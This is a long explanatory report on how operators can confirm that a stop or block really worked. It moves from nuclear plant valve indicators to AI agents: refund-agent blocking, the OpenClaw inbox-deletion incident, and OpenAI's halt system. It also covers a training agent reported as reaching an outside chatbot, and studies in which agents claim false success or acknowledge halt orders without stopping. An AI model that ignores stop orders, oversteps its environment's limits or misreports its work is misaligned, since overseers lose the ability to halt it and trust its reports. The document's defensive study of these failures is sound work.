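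The block gives each status a quality code. One code means the value is live and "confirmed good", another that it is live but "assumed good", and a third that there is no feedback and the value is "assumed good". Other codes mark a last known value, a failed signal and a simulated one. An engineer can therefore tell a measured "closed" from an assumed one, but the operator can tell them apart only if the screen shows the difference.

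The block can also run a valve that has no switches. It then uses its simulation-mode delay, three seconds by default, apparently before showing the valve as having arrived. An operator would see the valve "move" and then "close" with no evidence that it had done either. The delay makes the commanded state look more like a measurement than an instant change would. Maintenance staff can also configure the block to ignore a switch that the valve has.

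Simulation mode is useful for training but carries a similar risk. In this mode, Rockwell's block behaves as though it had a working valve, while keeping its real outputs off and ignoring communication faults. The block has a separate status for simulation, which a screen would need to show prominently. The "observe" mode in Shaw's gateway for AI agents has much the same effect, because it records a denial but lets the action go ahead.

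When the block first runs after a restart, it discards any earlier commands and takes the valve's current state as its starting point. Restoring its last command instead could make it show an outdated position if someone had moved the valve in the meantime.

### When the confirming sensor is wrong

This logic depends on the switches. In *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train*, Trager (1984) examined five cases from 1982 and 1983 in which an emergency feedwater pump at a US reactor was unavailable and no one noticed at first. A steam turbine drove each pump. If a valve on the steam line tripped shut, the pump would not start until someone latched the valve open again.

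At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, an operator apparently pressed "trip" instead of "stop" while taking a pump out of service on 3 August 1983. The control room had a light to show that the valve had tripped, but it stayed off because the limit switch behind it was out of adjustment. The staff discovered the fault on 11 August, when the falling water level in a steam generator should have started the pump but didn't. The pump had been unavailable for eight days, five more than the plant's licence allowed.

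A similar fault occurred at Salem Unit 2 that October, when a worker turned the valve's handwheel after a test but did not finish latching the valve. This time the light came on, and an operator noticed it about an hour after the test. The faults were alike and the reactors were on the same site, so the working switch is the obvious explanation for most of the difference. However, the operator at Unit 2 may have been more attentive, and two cases can't establish how much a working switch helps.

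The light at Salem Unit 1 also came on only when the valve was tripped, so an unlit light could mean either that the valve was ready or that the switch had failed. The plant decided to add a light for the latched condition, which would have to be on before anyone could assume the pump was available. Until then, someone went to look at the valve every day. The new light was still not in place the following May.

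The Ginna plant in New York already had a light of this kind, and it was wrong too. In December 1983, insulation workers apparently knocked the valve's trip lever. Insulation debris in the linkage kept the valve from moving far enough to operate the limit switch, so the red "open" light stayed on. The green "closed" light took its signal from the same switch, so when it stayed off, it seemed to confirm the red light but added no evidence. An operator found the tripped valve while walking through the plant.

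Other emergency pumps were available in all five cases, and Trager judged the safety significance to be minor. The cases are still useful because several of the plants had already tried to prevent this kind of error. At Sequoyah, operators had to hold a switch for ten seconds to latch the valve, and nothing in the control room showed whether it had latched. After the pump failed to start, the plant put up a reminder and had someone inspect the valve on every shift, but did not add an indicator. Trager accepted that decision, noting that some people thought control rooms might already have too many indicators.

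DOE's guide says that staff should check remote indicators against other evidence, because the sensor, the signal transmission or the display can fail, and some of these failures have gone undetected for a significant time. Indicating lights alone therefore do not exempt a valve from independent verification. Where possible, a second person should go to the valve and combine the physical check with another method, such as a flow reading.

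The guide recommends independence between people as well as between instruments. A verifier who watches a colleague read the procedure and turn the valve will naturally assume that the colleague did it correctly. DOE recommends that the verifier come later and identify the valve afresh from the procedure and the valve's label. Some tasks, such as tightening bolts in a set order, can't be checked afterward, so the verifier has to watch.

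A check must not disturb the state it is meant to confirm. To verify a hand-operated valve, the verifier tries to turn it slightly towards closed. The valve will not move if it is closed; if it is open, it will move a little, and the verifier then turns it back. Nobody should open a closed valve to prove that it was closed, because even a small opening can release hazardous material.

A functional test can give stronger evidence, but only for the parts it exercises. Running water through a whole system at full flow can prove that its valves are in the right positions. The test proves much less if the pump only circulates water back to its own supply, because the main valves could still be shut. A report that the pump "passed its test" would not show which test was run.

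If the verifier finds the valve in the wrong position, DOE instructs them to stop and tell a supervisor rather than correct it, because the verifier may be mistaken. The same caution seems sensible when two instruments disagree, because the discrepancy doesn't show whether the fault is in the equipment or the sensor.

### Showing that a protection is unavailable

The operators also needed to know that the turbine-driven pumps would not start if ordered to. Nobody had given that order, so there was no failed command for an alarm to detect.

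In nuclear plants, a bypassed and inoperable status indication shows which safety systems staff have switched off, overridden or left unable to work, often after maintenance or testing. At Three Mile Island, operators had only position lights for the closed feedwater valves. A bypass display could have shown them that emergency feedwater was unavailable, ideally before the accident began.

Modern controllers routinely provide some of this information. Rockwell's valve block has one status for a bypassed interlock (a condition that prevents an unsafe movement) and another for a valve that maintenance staff have taken out of service. If the valve isn't ready, further values give the reason.

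After the accident, the NRC considered requiring bypass displays at 71 older plants. Newer plants had already committed to following Regulatory Guide 1.47, which covers such displays. The NRC's *Task I.D* gives an estimated installation cost of $644,500 per plant and a total of $48.6 million, including maintenance and the NRC's own work. The NRC expected the displays to spare the public about 12,000 person-rem (radiation dose added up over everyone exposed), at a cost of roughly $4,000 per person-rem. In 1995 the NRC adopted a value of $2,000 per person-rem for such decisions, and by that standard the displays would have cost about twice as much as they were worth.

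The estimated benefit was little better than a guess, though, because it depended on an assumption that the displays would reduce operator error by about 2 percent on average. The NRC acknowledged that the real effect could vary widely. It gave the proposal medium priority and closed the matter without new requirements for the older plants. Applicants for new plants must provide the displays under 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(v).

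### The cost objection

Owners could reasonably object that indicators were rarely wrong and that making them all more reliable would cost too much. The NRC accepted part of this argument. The Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had used control room lights for its regular checks on emergency cooling valves, and the NRC's inspection division asked whether staff should have gone to the valves instead. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications (BWR) Section 4.5.1* (1986) allows staff to use the lights. The agency had concluded from a search of plants' incident reports that wrong valve indications were too rare to justify requiring checks at the valve itself.

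This finding supports relying on position lights rather than removing them, but it is based on incident reports, which can include only errors that somebody noticed. A separate engineering code required staff to compare each remote indicator with its valve at least once every two years. Between comparisons, a faulty switch could mislead operators for a long time unless a test or another instrument revealed the fault.

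Beaver Valley's owner made a narrower complaint in its 1995 request. The plant's licence required both position indicators on each valve to work, and if one failed, the plant had seven days to repair it or begin shutting down. The owner argued that this could force an unnecessary shutdown, which carries its own risks, even though the other indicator still worked. The complaint seems fair, because a rule that penalises a plant when an extra sensor fails gives owners a reason not to install one.

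The broadest challenge came in December 2004 from the owners of boiling-water reactors, a different design from the one at Three Mile Island. The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) asks the NRC to drop the special requirements for relief-valve indicators at these plants. It argues mainly that a valve stuck open in a boiling-water reactor causes a mild loss of pressure, and that the core stays cool as long as the water level is maintained. Operators respond to the reactor's pressure and to the temperature of the pool that receives the steam. Better-protected instruments measure both, so operators would act much the same way whether or not they knew the valve's position.

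Replacing one plant's acoustic monitors with the same type could cost more than $400,000, and another plant spent more than $2.5 million on a different system. The work also exposed staff to radiation. Acoustic monitoring had done very well in EPRI's tests, which showed that the sensors could distinguish an open valve from a shut one but not that they could survive twenty years inside a reactor building. The owners reported poor experience with the monitors in service, and staff at some plants had to disconnect and store the cables during maintenance shutdowns to prevent damage.

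The owners had an obvious financial interest, and parts of their case were weaker. They suggested temperature sensors on the discharge pipes as an alternative, but a similar sensor had failed to alert the operators at Three Mile Island. They also acknowledged that the newer systems were better at showing how often a valve had opened and closed after a shutdown, and several owners planned to keep them for everyday use.

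The owners still proposed to rely on pressure and pool temperature, which are independent evidence of an open valve's effects, rather than on commands. Their reasoning doesn't apply to pressurized-water reactors like Three Mile Island, where, they agreed, a stuck-open valve can affect core cooling and the operators' response.

By 2004 the NRC had revised its model licence conditions to let boiling-water plants move the indicators out of the rules that could force a shutdown, the most expensive consequence of the requirement. Many plants had already done so. It is unclear whether the agency granted the rest of the owners' request. The underlying requirement survived, and in 2007 the NRC's criteria for reviewing new plants still included direct indication of relief and safety valve position.

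## From a block request to a stopped action in an AI agent system

Plant engineers can attach a sensor to a valve, but an AI agent's refund request may pass through the program that runs the agent, a gateway, a queue and the payment provider's own systems before any money moves. These often run on computers that belong to different companies. A "Block payments" button sends its order to one or two of these places, and a success message from one is little evidence about the others. Most of the evidence in this section concerns AI agents directly, but it consists largely of release notes, news reports and design proposals, with few measurements.

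### Six places that could stop a refund

The refund operator's order could go to any of these places:

| Where the order goes | What it can stop | What comes back | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message in the agent's conversation | Further steps, if the model reads the message and follows it | "Delivered", or the agent's reply that it has stopped | Whether anything would prevent the next refund |
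| An approval prompt | The one refund awaiting an answer | A recorded denial | Whether other refunds need approval |
| A tool gateway | New refund calls that pass through it | Acceptance of the rule, then a denial for each refused call | Refunds already past the gateway or on another route |
| The credential service | Requests that use the agent's key, from any program | "Revoked" | Whether the payment provider still accepts the key |
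| A network rule | New connections from the agent's machine to the provider | Confirmation that the rule is in place | Open connections, and requests the provider already holds |
| The operating system | The agent's own program | Notice that the process has ended | Programs it started, jobs on other machines and automatic restarts |

The message is the weakest of these because it isn't an enforcement point and may arrive late. The program that runs an agent often passes new messages to the model only between steps, so "stop" can wait until a long step is over. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat, have worked on this delay. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2 list an improvement that lets users on some connections correct ongoing work before the model finishes its response. If the agent replies that it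 has stopped, the operator has only the agent's report, which may be false.

An approval prompt is an enforcement point only if the software holds the call until someone answers. Telling an agent to "ask me first" is only an instruction, though to the user it may look like an enforced prompt for weeks. Even when the software holds the call, developers have to check that a denial works. In May 2026 OpenClaw added a test scenario to check that the agent stops cleanly when a user refuses to let it read a local file. People who face too many prompts may also start approving them without reading them.

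Revoking a key covers more routes than a gateway rule because it affects every program that uses the key. But under the widely used OAuth standard for revoking access tokens, a server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a valid token or received an invalid one, on the grounds that an invalid token is already useless. A dashboard that submits the wrong token will therefore receive a success code while the agent's real token still works.

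A network rule is less selective and might block all of the agent's requests to the payment provider, including harmless lookups of earlier refunds. If the dashboard reads the provider's ledger from the same machine, the rule would also block that independent check. The status should then change to unknown, even though this is when the operator most wants to know whether the block worked.

Ending an agent's process may not stop its task permanently, because some agents are designed to resume work after a restart. OpenClaw has resumed eligible interrupted tasks since version 2026.9.2. This is useful after a power cut, but not when a person ended the process to stop the task. The software therefore needs to record that someone cancelled the task rather than just interrupted it.

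### Why an accepted block may have no effect

*Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026), from the software testing newsletter AI in Testing Daily, describes what often happens when someone cancels an agent's task. The screen changes at once and the server returns a success code, but helper agents, commands and database writes can continue for minutes. The newsletter summarises other people's work and gives no measure of how common this is. But the causes are ordinary, and nearly all of them could occur in the refund case even if the gateway worked correctly and the agent did not try to avoid the block.

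Suppose one refund passed the gateway at 09:59:59, a second before the operator pressed the button. When the gateway accepts the block at 10:00:01, the payment provider is already processing that refund. The gateway can block only requests that arrive later. To recall the earlier refund, the company has to send the provider a separate cancellation, which needs its own confirmation. An operator who reads "Blocked" at 10:00:01 as meaning that no more money will move is therefore wrong.

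The two refunds that went out at 10:00:04 had been waiting in a queue beyond the gateway. Companies use queues so that a slow payment provider doesn't hold up everything else. The agent's call ends when the request joins the queue, and a separate program, usually called a worker, sends it later. If the worker uses its own key, revoking the agent's key wouldn't have stopped the refunds either. The company could pause the queue, or make the worker check immediately before sending each payment that the permission still holds.

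A retry can complete a refund that seemed to have failed. A worker might send a request at 09:59:50, receive no answer, record a failure, and send it again at 10:00:20. Payment systems commonly attach a unique identifier to each refund so that the provider doesn't pay it twice, but the provider can still pay on the retry if the first request didn't go through. An operator who looked at the screen at 10:00:10 would see a block in place and a failed refund, with no reason to expect the payment ten seconds later.

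The software that manages queues and retries can itself be faulty. In *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested Conductor, a product that runs chains of tasks for other programs. It ran multiple copies of the same task at once unexpectedly often. More seriously, it sometimes marked a chain as completed when the tasks had never run. Orkes, which sells the product and paid for the tests, has since patched the serious faults. Kingsbury wasn't testing AI agents, but a company could easily use such software to block one, with one task closing the gateway and another revoking a key. The same fault would then mark the block as completed when neither task had run.

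Cached credentials cause a different delay. Checking every request with the credential service takes time, so many systems reuse a recent answer. If the payment provider approved the agent's key at 10:00:00 and keeps that answer for five minutes, it will accept the key until 10:05:00, even if the operator also revokes the key at 10:00:10. Until then, the dashboard would be wrong to show "Payments blocked" just because the credential service correctly reports the key as "Revoked".

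An agent may also have passed part of its work to sub-agents. For example, it might have started a helper at 09:55 to handle refunds for damaged goods, while the operator's block names only the main agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that sub-agents may have their own credentials and separate memories. Blocking the main agent's key might then not stop the helper, and a message in the main agent's conversation might never reach it. AI in Testing Daily describes a similar problem with parallel work, where the system cancels one branch while another continues to make outside calls.

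An empty list of helpers on the dashboard is weak evidence that every helper has stopped, because an entry can also disappear when the software cleans up its records. For example, a May 2026 release of OpenClaw fixed a fault that could hide certain helper runs after a cleanup.

The same release fixed a delay in the stop mechanism. A stop can be late because it shares a queue with the work it is supposed to interrupt. In this case, while text was arriving quickly from a model, the program could be too busy to run the timers meant to cancel an overdue request. The fix made the program pause between bursts so that the timers could fire.

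When an agent runs code, it starts other programs, and these may also keep running after the agent's own process ends. AI in Testing Daily recommends having the operating system end the whole group of related processes, then checking that they have ended. If the refund agent had started a script to work through a spreadsheet of customers, the script could still be issuing refunds at 10:10, long after the dashboard had correctly reported that the agent's process had ended.

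The last cause is the loss of an instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, its context, so on long tasks the program running the agent replaces older messages with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. If the operator wrote "no refunds over $100 without my approval" at 09:00 and the summary at 10:30 leaves it out, the model will continue without the limit. A dashboard that shows the limit as active because somebody typed it will be wrong from then on, even though nothing in the payment system will have changed.

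Models can also lose track of instructions that are still in their context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them specifically to remember them helped. In one evaluation, people had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a public post on GitHub, although the restrictions around it were also supposed to prevent outside posts.

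### The OpenClaw incident of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that the AI agent OpenClaw was rapidly deleting her inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting". Her thread included screenshots of her messages ordering the agent to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to her Mac mini, the desktop computer running the agent, and stopped it there.

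Two protections had failed, and Yue explained the first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she said that during compaction the agent had lost the instruction to confirm. PC Gamer quotes her as calling it a "rookie mistake", because the same workflow had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. A real inbox probably holds far more text, which would make compaction more likely. If so, the agent's good results on a small inbox gave her very little evidence of how it would handle a large one.

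The reason her stop messages did nothing is less certain. Another user told Yue that the word "stop" on its own would have aborted the task, and that she would have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. PC Gamer found "do not do that" and some variations on "stop" in her screenshots, but never the word by itself. Yue's statement that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

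A test release of OpenClaw, 2026.2.24, gives this explanation some support. The release added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and similar phrases to the list that triggers an abort, along with the exact words "do not do that". It also accepted punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". Earlier versions probably treated these phrases as ordinary conversation. If so, Yue's phone could have delivered every message correctly while the abort function never ran.

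Under the revised rule, a stop phrase still counts only when it is the whole message, because "stop when you reach March" shouldn't abort a task. But a frightened user may well type "stop, those are my work emails", which would go to the model as conversation. A button that sends a fixed abort command avoids the problem, as long as the command goes to the program running the agent and not to the model.

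Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database states only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, but neither the apology nor the promise would help Yue find out which emails had gone. Her mail provider's records would be a much better source for that.

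PC Gamer also speculated that none of it was real, because its writer thought anyone would try a plain "stop" first, though the writer conceded that people may behave differently when they panic. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had close to 10 million views, which helps explain why so many people diagnosed the fault from a few screenshots.

Yue says she finally stopped the agent by ending it on the machine that hosted it. This control worked without the model having to read anything or remember an earlier promise, but she had to be near the computer. An operator supervising agents in a distant data centre can't be, so a remote stop button has to trigger the same control and then show whether the processes have ended.

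### Withdrawing permission in the middle of a task

Permission given at the start of a task reflects what people knew then. Suppose the refund agent began a batch at 09:00 and the suspicious refunds appeared just before 10:00. If the system checks permission only when a batch begins, the current batch will run to its end and the operator's block will apply only from the next one.

Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on how agents receive and use authority, therefore argue for a check at every tool call. A valid key shows which agent is asking, but not whether a person still wants that agent to make this payment. The check should consider who delegated the task, what it covers and whether the permission is still in force. They also want people to be able to intervene while the work is running, and they count enforcement during a task among the field's main unresolved gaps.

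Long tasks make the case stronger because a problem may show up only across a series of actions. One $90 refund looks normal, but forty to the same address do not. After its trouble with the long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Such a monitor would be little use if the agent's permission, once granted, lasted until the task ended.

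The order of operations matters. AI in Testing Daily reports a five-step sequence by the researchers Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti:

1. Revoke permission for the main agent and all its helpers.
2. Cancel the main agent.
3. Cancel the helpers.
4. Make storage refuse late writes from the cancelled task.
5. Issue a receipt with evidence that the work has ended.

Revoking access before cancelling the main agent should make the helpers' calls fail, though the helpers may keep running for a moment. If the system cancelled the main agent first, the helpers could keep acting until their own cancellations arrived.

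The fourth step, fencing, blocks writes from work that the earlier steps failed to stop. Each write carries the identity of the task that made it, and once somebody cancels the task, the database rejects any further writes under that identity. It would reject a late "refund approved" entry even if no one had found the helper that sent it. The newsletter also describes SoundGate, a separate program by Sajjad Khan that does this and adds about a millisecond to each write, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to choose its next action. Fencing can protect only storage that takes part in the scheme, so the payment provider would need an equivalent check.

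Another approach, proposed in *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to keep the passwords and keys for outside services in a gateway and never give them to the agent. The agent instead receives a token that works only for its declared task and that a separate component can revoke. This prevents the agent's program from holding an old key in memory, but it doesn't remove the queue beyond the gateway. AgenticOS is also a proposed architecture, not a commercial product.

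Revoking an agent's permission mid-task can also cause errors. Suppose the revocation takes effect after the provider has paid a refund but before the agent has marked the order as refunded. A colleague who takes over may well refund the order again because the refund still looks unpaid. An operator who blocks an agent mid-task therefore needs a list of the steps it had begun but not finished. The designer also has to decide what happens when the permission service fails. Refusing every call would halt legitimate work, but relying on the last known permission could let a blocked agent keep running.

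When an enforcement point refuses a call, it should leave a record. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, logs requests to the company's cloud services, although Amazon built it for software in general and not specifically for AI agents. If a service refuses a request for lack of permission, the entry can give the time, the requester's identity and network address, the operation and an error code such as "AccessDenied". Amazon produces the record, not the agent, so it is good evidence that the request failed. It doesn't show what the agent did through another company's service. As with the payment ledger, an absence of new entries is weak evidence that the block works.

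The AgenticOS proposal would also log which version of the policy each decision used. In the refund case, if a component allowed the refund at 10:00:04 under the old version, the block hadn't reached that component yet. If it allowed the refund under the new version, the rule had arrived but didn't cover the refund. Without the version number, both cases would look like a payment that got past a block.

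### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI has built mid-task revocation into the system that supplies its research jobs with model output. In November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it controls its models from training to release, and a separate document, *Control Room*, which describes a central system for tracking research jobs, including those in which models act as agents. OpenAI says Control Room halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

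A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), describes how a job is stopped. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The stop therefore happens outside the job, and a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that it works even if the researcher who wrote the job's code didn't include a way to stop it.

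The 35-second delay comes from caching, as with the revoked payment key. The software caches a job's permission for a short time and may keep answering requests until the cache expires. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Thirty-five seconds is short for a person reading a screen, but a large group of agents can do a lot in that time. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If that many agents each requested output once every ten seconds, they could make 35,000 more requests before the halt was complete.

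Control Room also blocks requests by default if it breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. This is sensible for research, where an interrupted job costs money but rarely harms a customer. It also makes an outage visible quickly, because work stops. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with its most advanced models, and the company was extending it to others in November. Customer-facing services have separate arrangements.

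OpenAI has disclosed the time limit, the reason for the delay and what happens when the control fails. The two news accounts give no comparable detail on how staff confirm that a particular halt has worked. Neither describes what the operator's screen shows during the 35 seconds, or a measurement of the job's output that doesn't depend on Control Room. A refused request is strong evidence that the model didn't answer it. But a job might send no requests for several minutes while it waits for a program to finish, and the screen would need to distinguish that wait from a completed halt.

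Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop everything a job has already started. Without output, an agent can't choose a new action, but a program it started earlier could still be running. The refusal that 凤凰网科技 describes wouldn't by itself end that program, though OpenAI may well have other controls for this. In the refund case, the equivalent halt would prevent the agent from proposing more refunds, but the two already in the queue would still go out.

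The 35-second limit starts with the order, but an incident in September 2026 suggests that the time before the order can matter far more. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in a training exercise sent a question to an outside chatbot, which its environment was supposed to prevent. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that. A "kill switch" also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was spent deciding to stop the job and how much was spent getting it to stop. A faster halt would have shortened only the second part.

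OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically, so a halt no longer has to wait for an investigation to finish.

The company also tests this containment continually by having teams of its strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, lists new paths to the internet among the weaknesses these teams found. Repeated tests are much better evidence of containment than a configuration screen that shows the network as "offline", because they can reveal that the screen is wrong. They don't establish whether a halt order works, though, because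 a job could stay inside its boundary and keep running after the order. To find out how reliably the halt works, OpenAI would need to deliberately halt running jobs and measure when their output and other activity ceased.

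## What counts as confirmation that an agent was blocked

An agent's own report that it has stopped is the easiest evidence to get but also the weakest, because AI agents often misreport their own work. Several research groups measured this misreporting in 2026, though almost always on tasks the agent was supposed to finish, not on orders to stop.

### The agent's own report

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with what had changed in the systems they worked on. Some of the records came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for payments, shopping and email. An agent that finishes a task writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and test programs separately check whether the apps' data changed as required. Among the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written either word, it had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

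This is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all success claims are false. Advani also left out 3,120 runs in which the agent gave no status, and two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished. The study used old models, such as GPT-4o.

Newer models did better on a second benchmark, tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests, but false success still made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was 45 to 48% for airline and retail tasks and only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the outcome, but Advani had only one such set of tasks and doesn't claim to have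 shown this.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve more recent models on long file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. The researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, then checked its records to see which files it had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final answer either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers chose demanding jobs because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in everyday use.

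The best figure for everyday use comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents.

Many of these agents had done real work and run checks. In one case, an agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for an older version of the software, and the new version had not yet started. A dashboard could make the same mistake by confirming a block on a test copy of the payment gateway, or on another agent with a similar name.

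All three studies concern claims to have done something, so applying them to an agent that says it has stopped is an inference. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task, but it is less obvious that training would reward them for appearing to stop. Still, even an honest agent may be wrong about whether it has stopped, because it may not know that a refund is queued or a helper is still running.

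*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports the closest direct test, in which agents received a halt order partway through a routine server check. When the order arrived as a message in the conversation, two older OpenAI models acknowledged it in 20 of 20 runs and stopped in none, typically finishing the job before mentioning the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though its order was less noticeable because it was added to the text of a command's output. These models are no longer current, but the result shows that an agent can acknowledge a halt order without stopping.

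Asking the agent to check its own records helps somewhat. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) monitored the internal activity of three small open models for signs of a false completion report, and prompted the model to review its evidence when the risk seemed high. This reduced false reports by about 41% on average, which still leaves far too many to base a safety status on the agent's report.

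### Why language-model judges miss false reports

A company might instead have a second language model, usually called a judge, read the record of the agent's work and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges with five sets of instructions on the tau2-bench records and measured them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1.0, and no combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65.

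The judges seemed to treat a confident ending as evidence that the task was complete. An agent can write "your refund has been processed" whether or not the refund exists, and judges rated runs with such language as more complete regardless of the outcome. Giving the judges more information didn't help much. The best judge scored 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and 0.63 when it received the full task specification.

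On AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, with no closing message to persuade them, and the best score was still 0.54. They tended to take a long, complicated series of calls as a sign of success, even if every call had only read data.

When Advani let each method flag 10% of the tau2-bench runs for review, a simple statistical classifier caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it relies on patterns of wording, so its flags don't show whether a particular refund went out.

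Newer judges with better instructions can perform far better than Advani's results suggest. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each coding agent's report, the records of its work and a list of common types of error to check for. The model found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. It found only 60% when they simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

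This is good enough for reviewing reports, but the agent's transcript can't show whether a block worked. Even a perfect reader would miss the two refunds that left the queue at 10:00:04, because a separate program sent them.

A program that reads the final state of the system can assess an agent's run more accurately than a language model can. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two approaches on 120 runs by agents that operate desktop software. The program agreed with human reviewers on 113 runs, and the language-model judge agreed with them on 95. The program could read the exact data in the application, whereas the judge had to infer much of it from what the agent happened to display.

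### Checks that don't rely on the agent

The most direct independent check is to read the target system after the order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries the reply to a request, from the effect channel, through which the request changes the outside world. The two can disagree, because a reply can report success when only part of the work happened, or a connection can time out after the work is complete.

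The proposed remedy is a separate check that only reads the system, so repeating it does no harm. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown". In a simulation with frequent faults, agents that simply retried after an unclear reply repeated an action, such as messaging a customer, in 72% of runs. With the check, this fell to 20%. Each condition had only 25 runs, and the simulation tested retries, not blocks, but a block order also has separate channels for the response and the effect. The gateway's "accepted" is the response, and the refunds in the ledger are the effect.

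For the refund agent, the dashboard would query the payment provider for every refund since 10:00:00 that came from the agent, its helpers or the queue. It should query the provider directly, not the company's copy of the ledger. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) makes a similar distinction for desktop software. In that setting, a success mark records only that the software delivered a click or keystroke, and the screen shows an application's rendering of a document, so the agent can check the saved file instead.

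If a language model carries out the check, it should not be given the agent's explanation. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, the checking model receives only the original task and access to the machine, not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for believing it has finished, so a persuasive account can't influence it. It also rejects evidence that appears only in a file the agent created for itself. Under that rule, an agent's own log entry reading "refunds halted" would not count as confirmation.

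The ledger shows completed payments, but an operator would also want to know whether the agent is still trying to make them, which outgoing traffic can show. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to observe an agent's network messages and its requests to the operating system. It works from outside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to report anything. An attempted refund followed by a refusal would be strong evidence that the block was holding. Seeing no attempts would be weak evidence, as is seeing no payments in the ledger, and traffic from one machine wouldn't show what is queued on another.

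A test action avoids waiting for the agent to try something. The dashboard itself attempts a harmless version of the forbidden action and expects a refusal. For the refund agent, it could request a one-cent refund to an account that the company owns. A refusal is convincing only under certain conditions:

- The test uses the agent's own key and follows the same route as its real refunds. A request from an administrator's account would test a different permission.
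- The same test succeeded shortly before the block. Otherwise the provider may be refusing it for an unrelated reason, such as a closed test account.
- The refusal identifies the block as its cause. A timeout or a complaint about a missing order number proves nothing about the block.

The test also has to be harmless if the block has failed, since the refund will then go through. The instructions for agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) recommend running risky checks on a copy of the system where possible, and confirming afterwards that they changed nothing important. But a refusal from a copy of the gateway doesn't show what the real gateway would do, so a real one-cent refund to the company itself seems a better choice here.

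Each test covers only the route it takes. If the main agent's test payment is blocked as intended, a helper with its own key may still be able to pay, and queued payments may still go through. An engineer might also have exempted the test account from the block, or blocked only that account. OpenAI applied the same principle when it repeatedly tried to break out of its own training environment, with many more routes and a much more inventive tester.

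### Checking that nothing else changed

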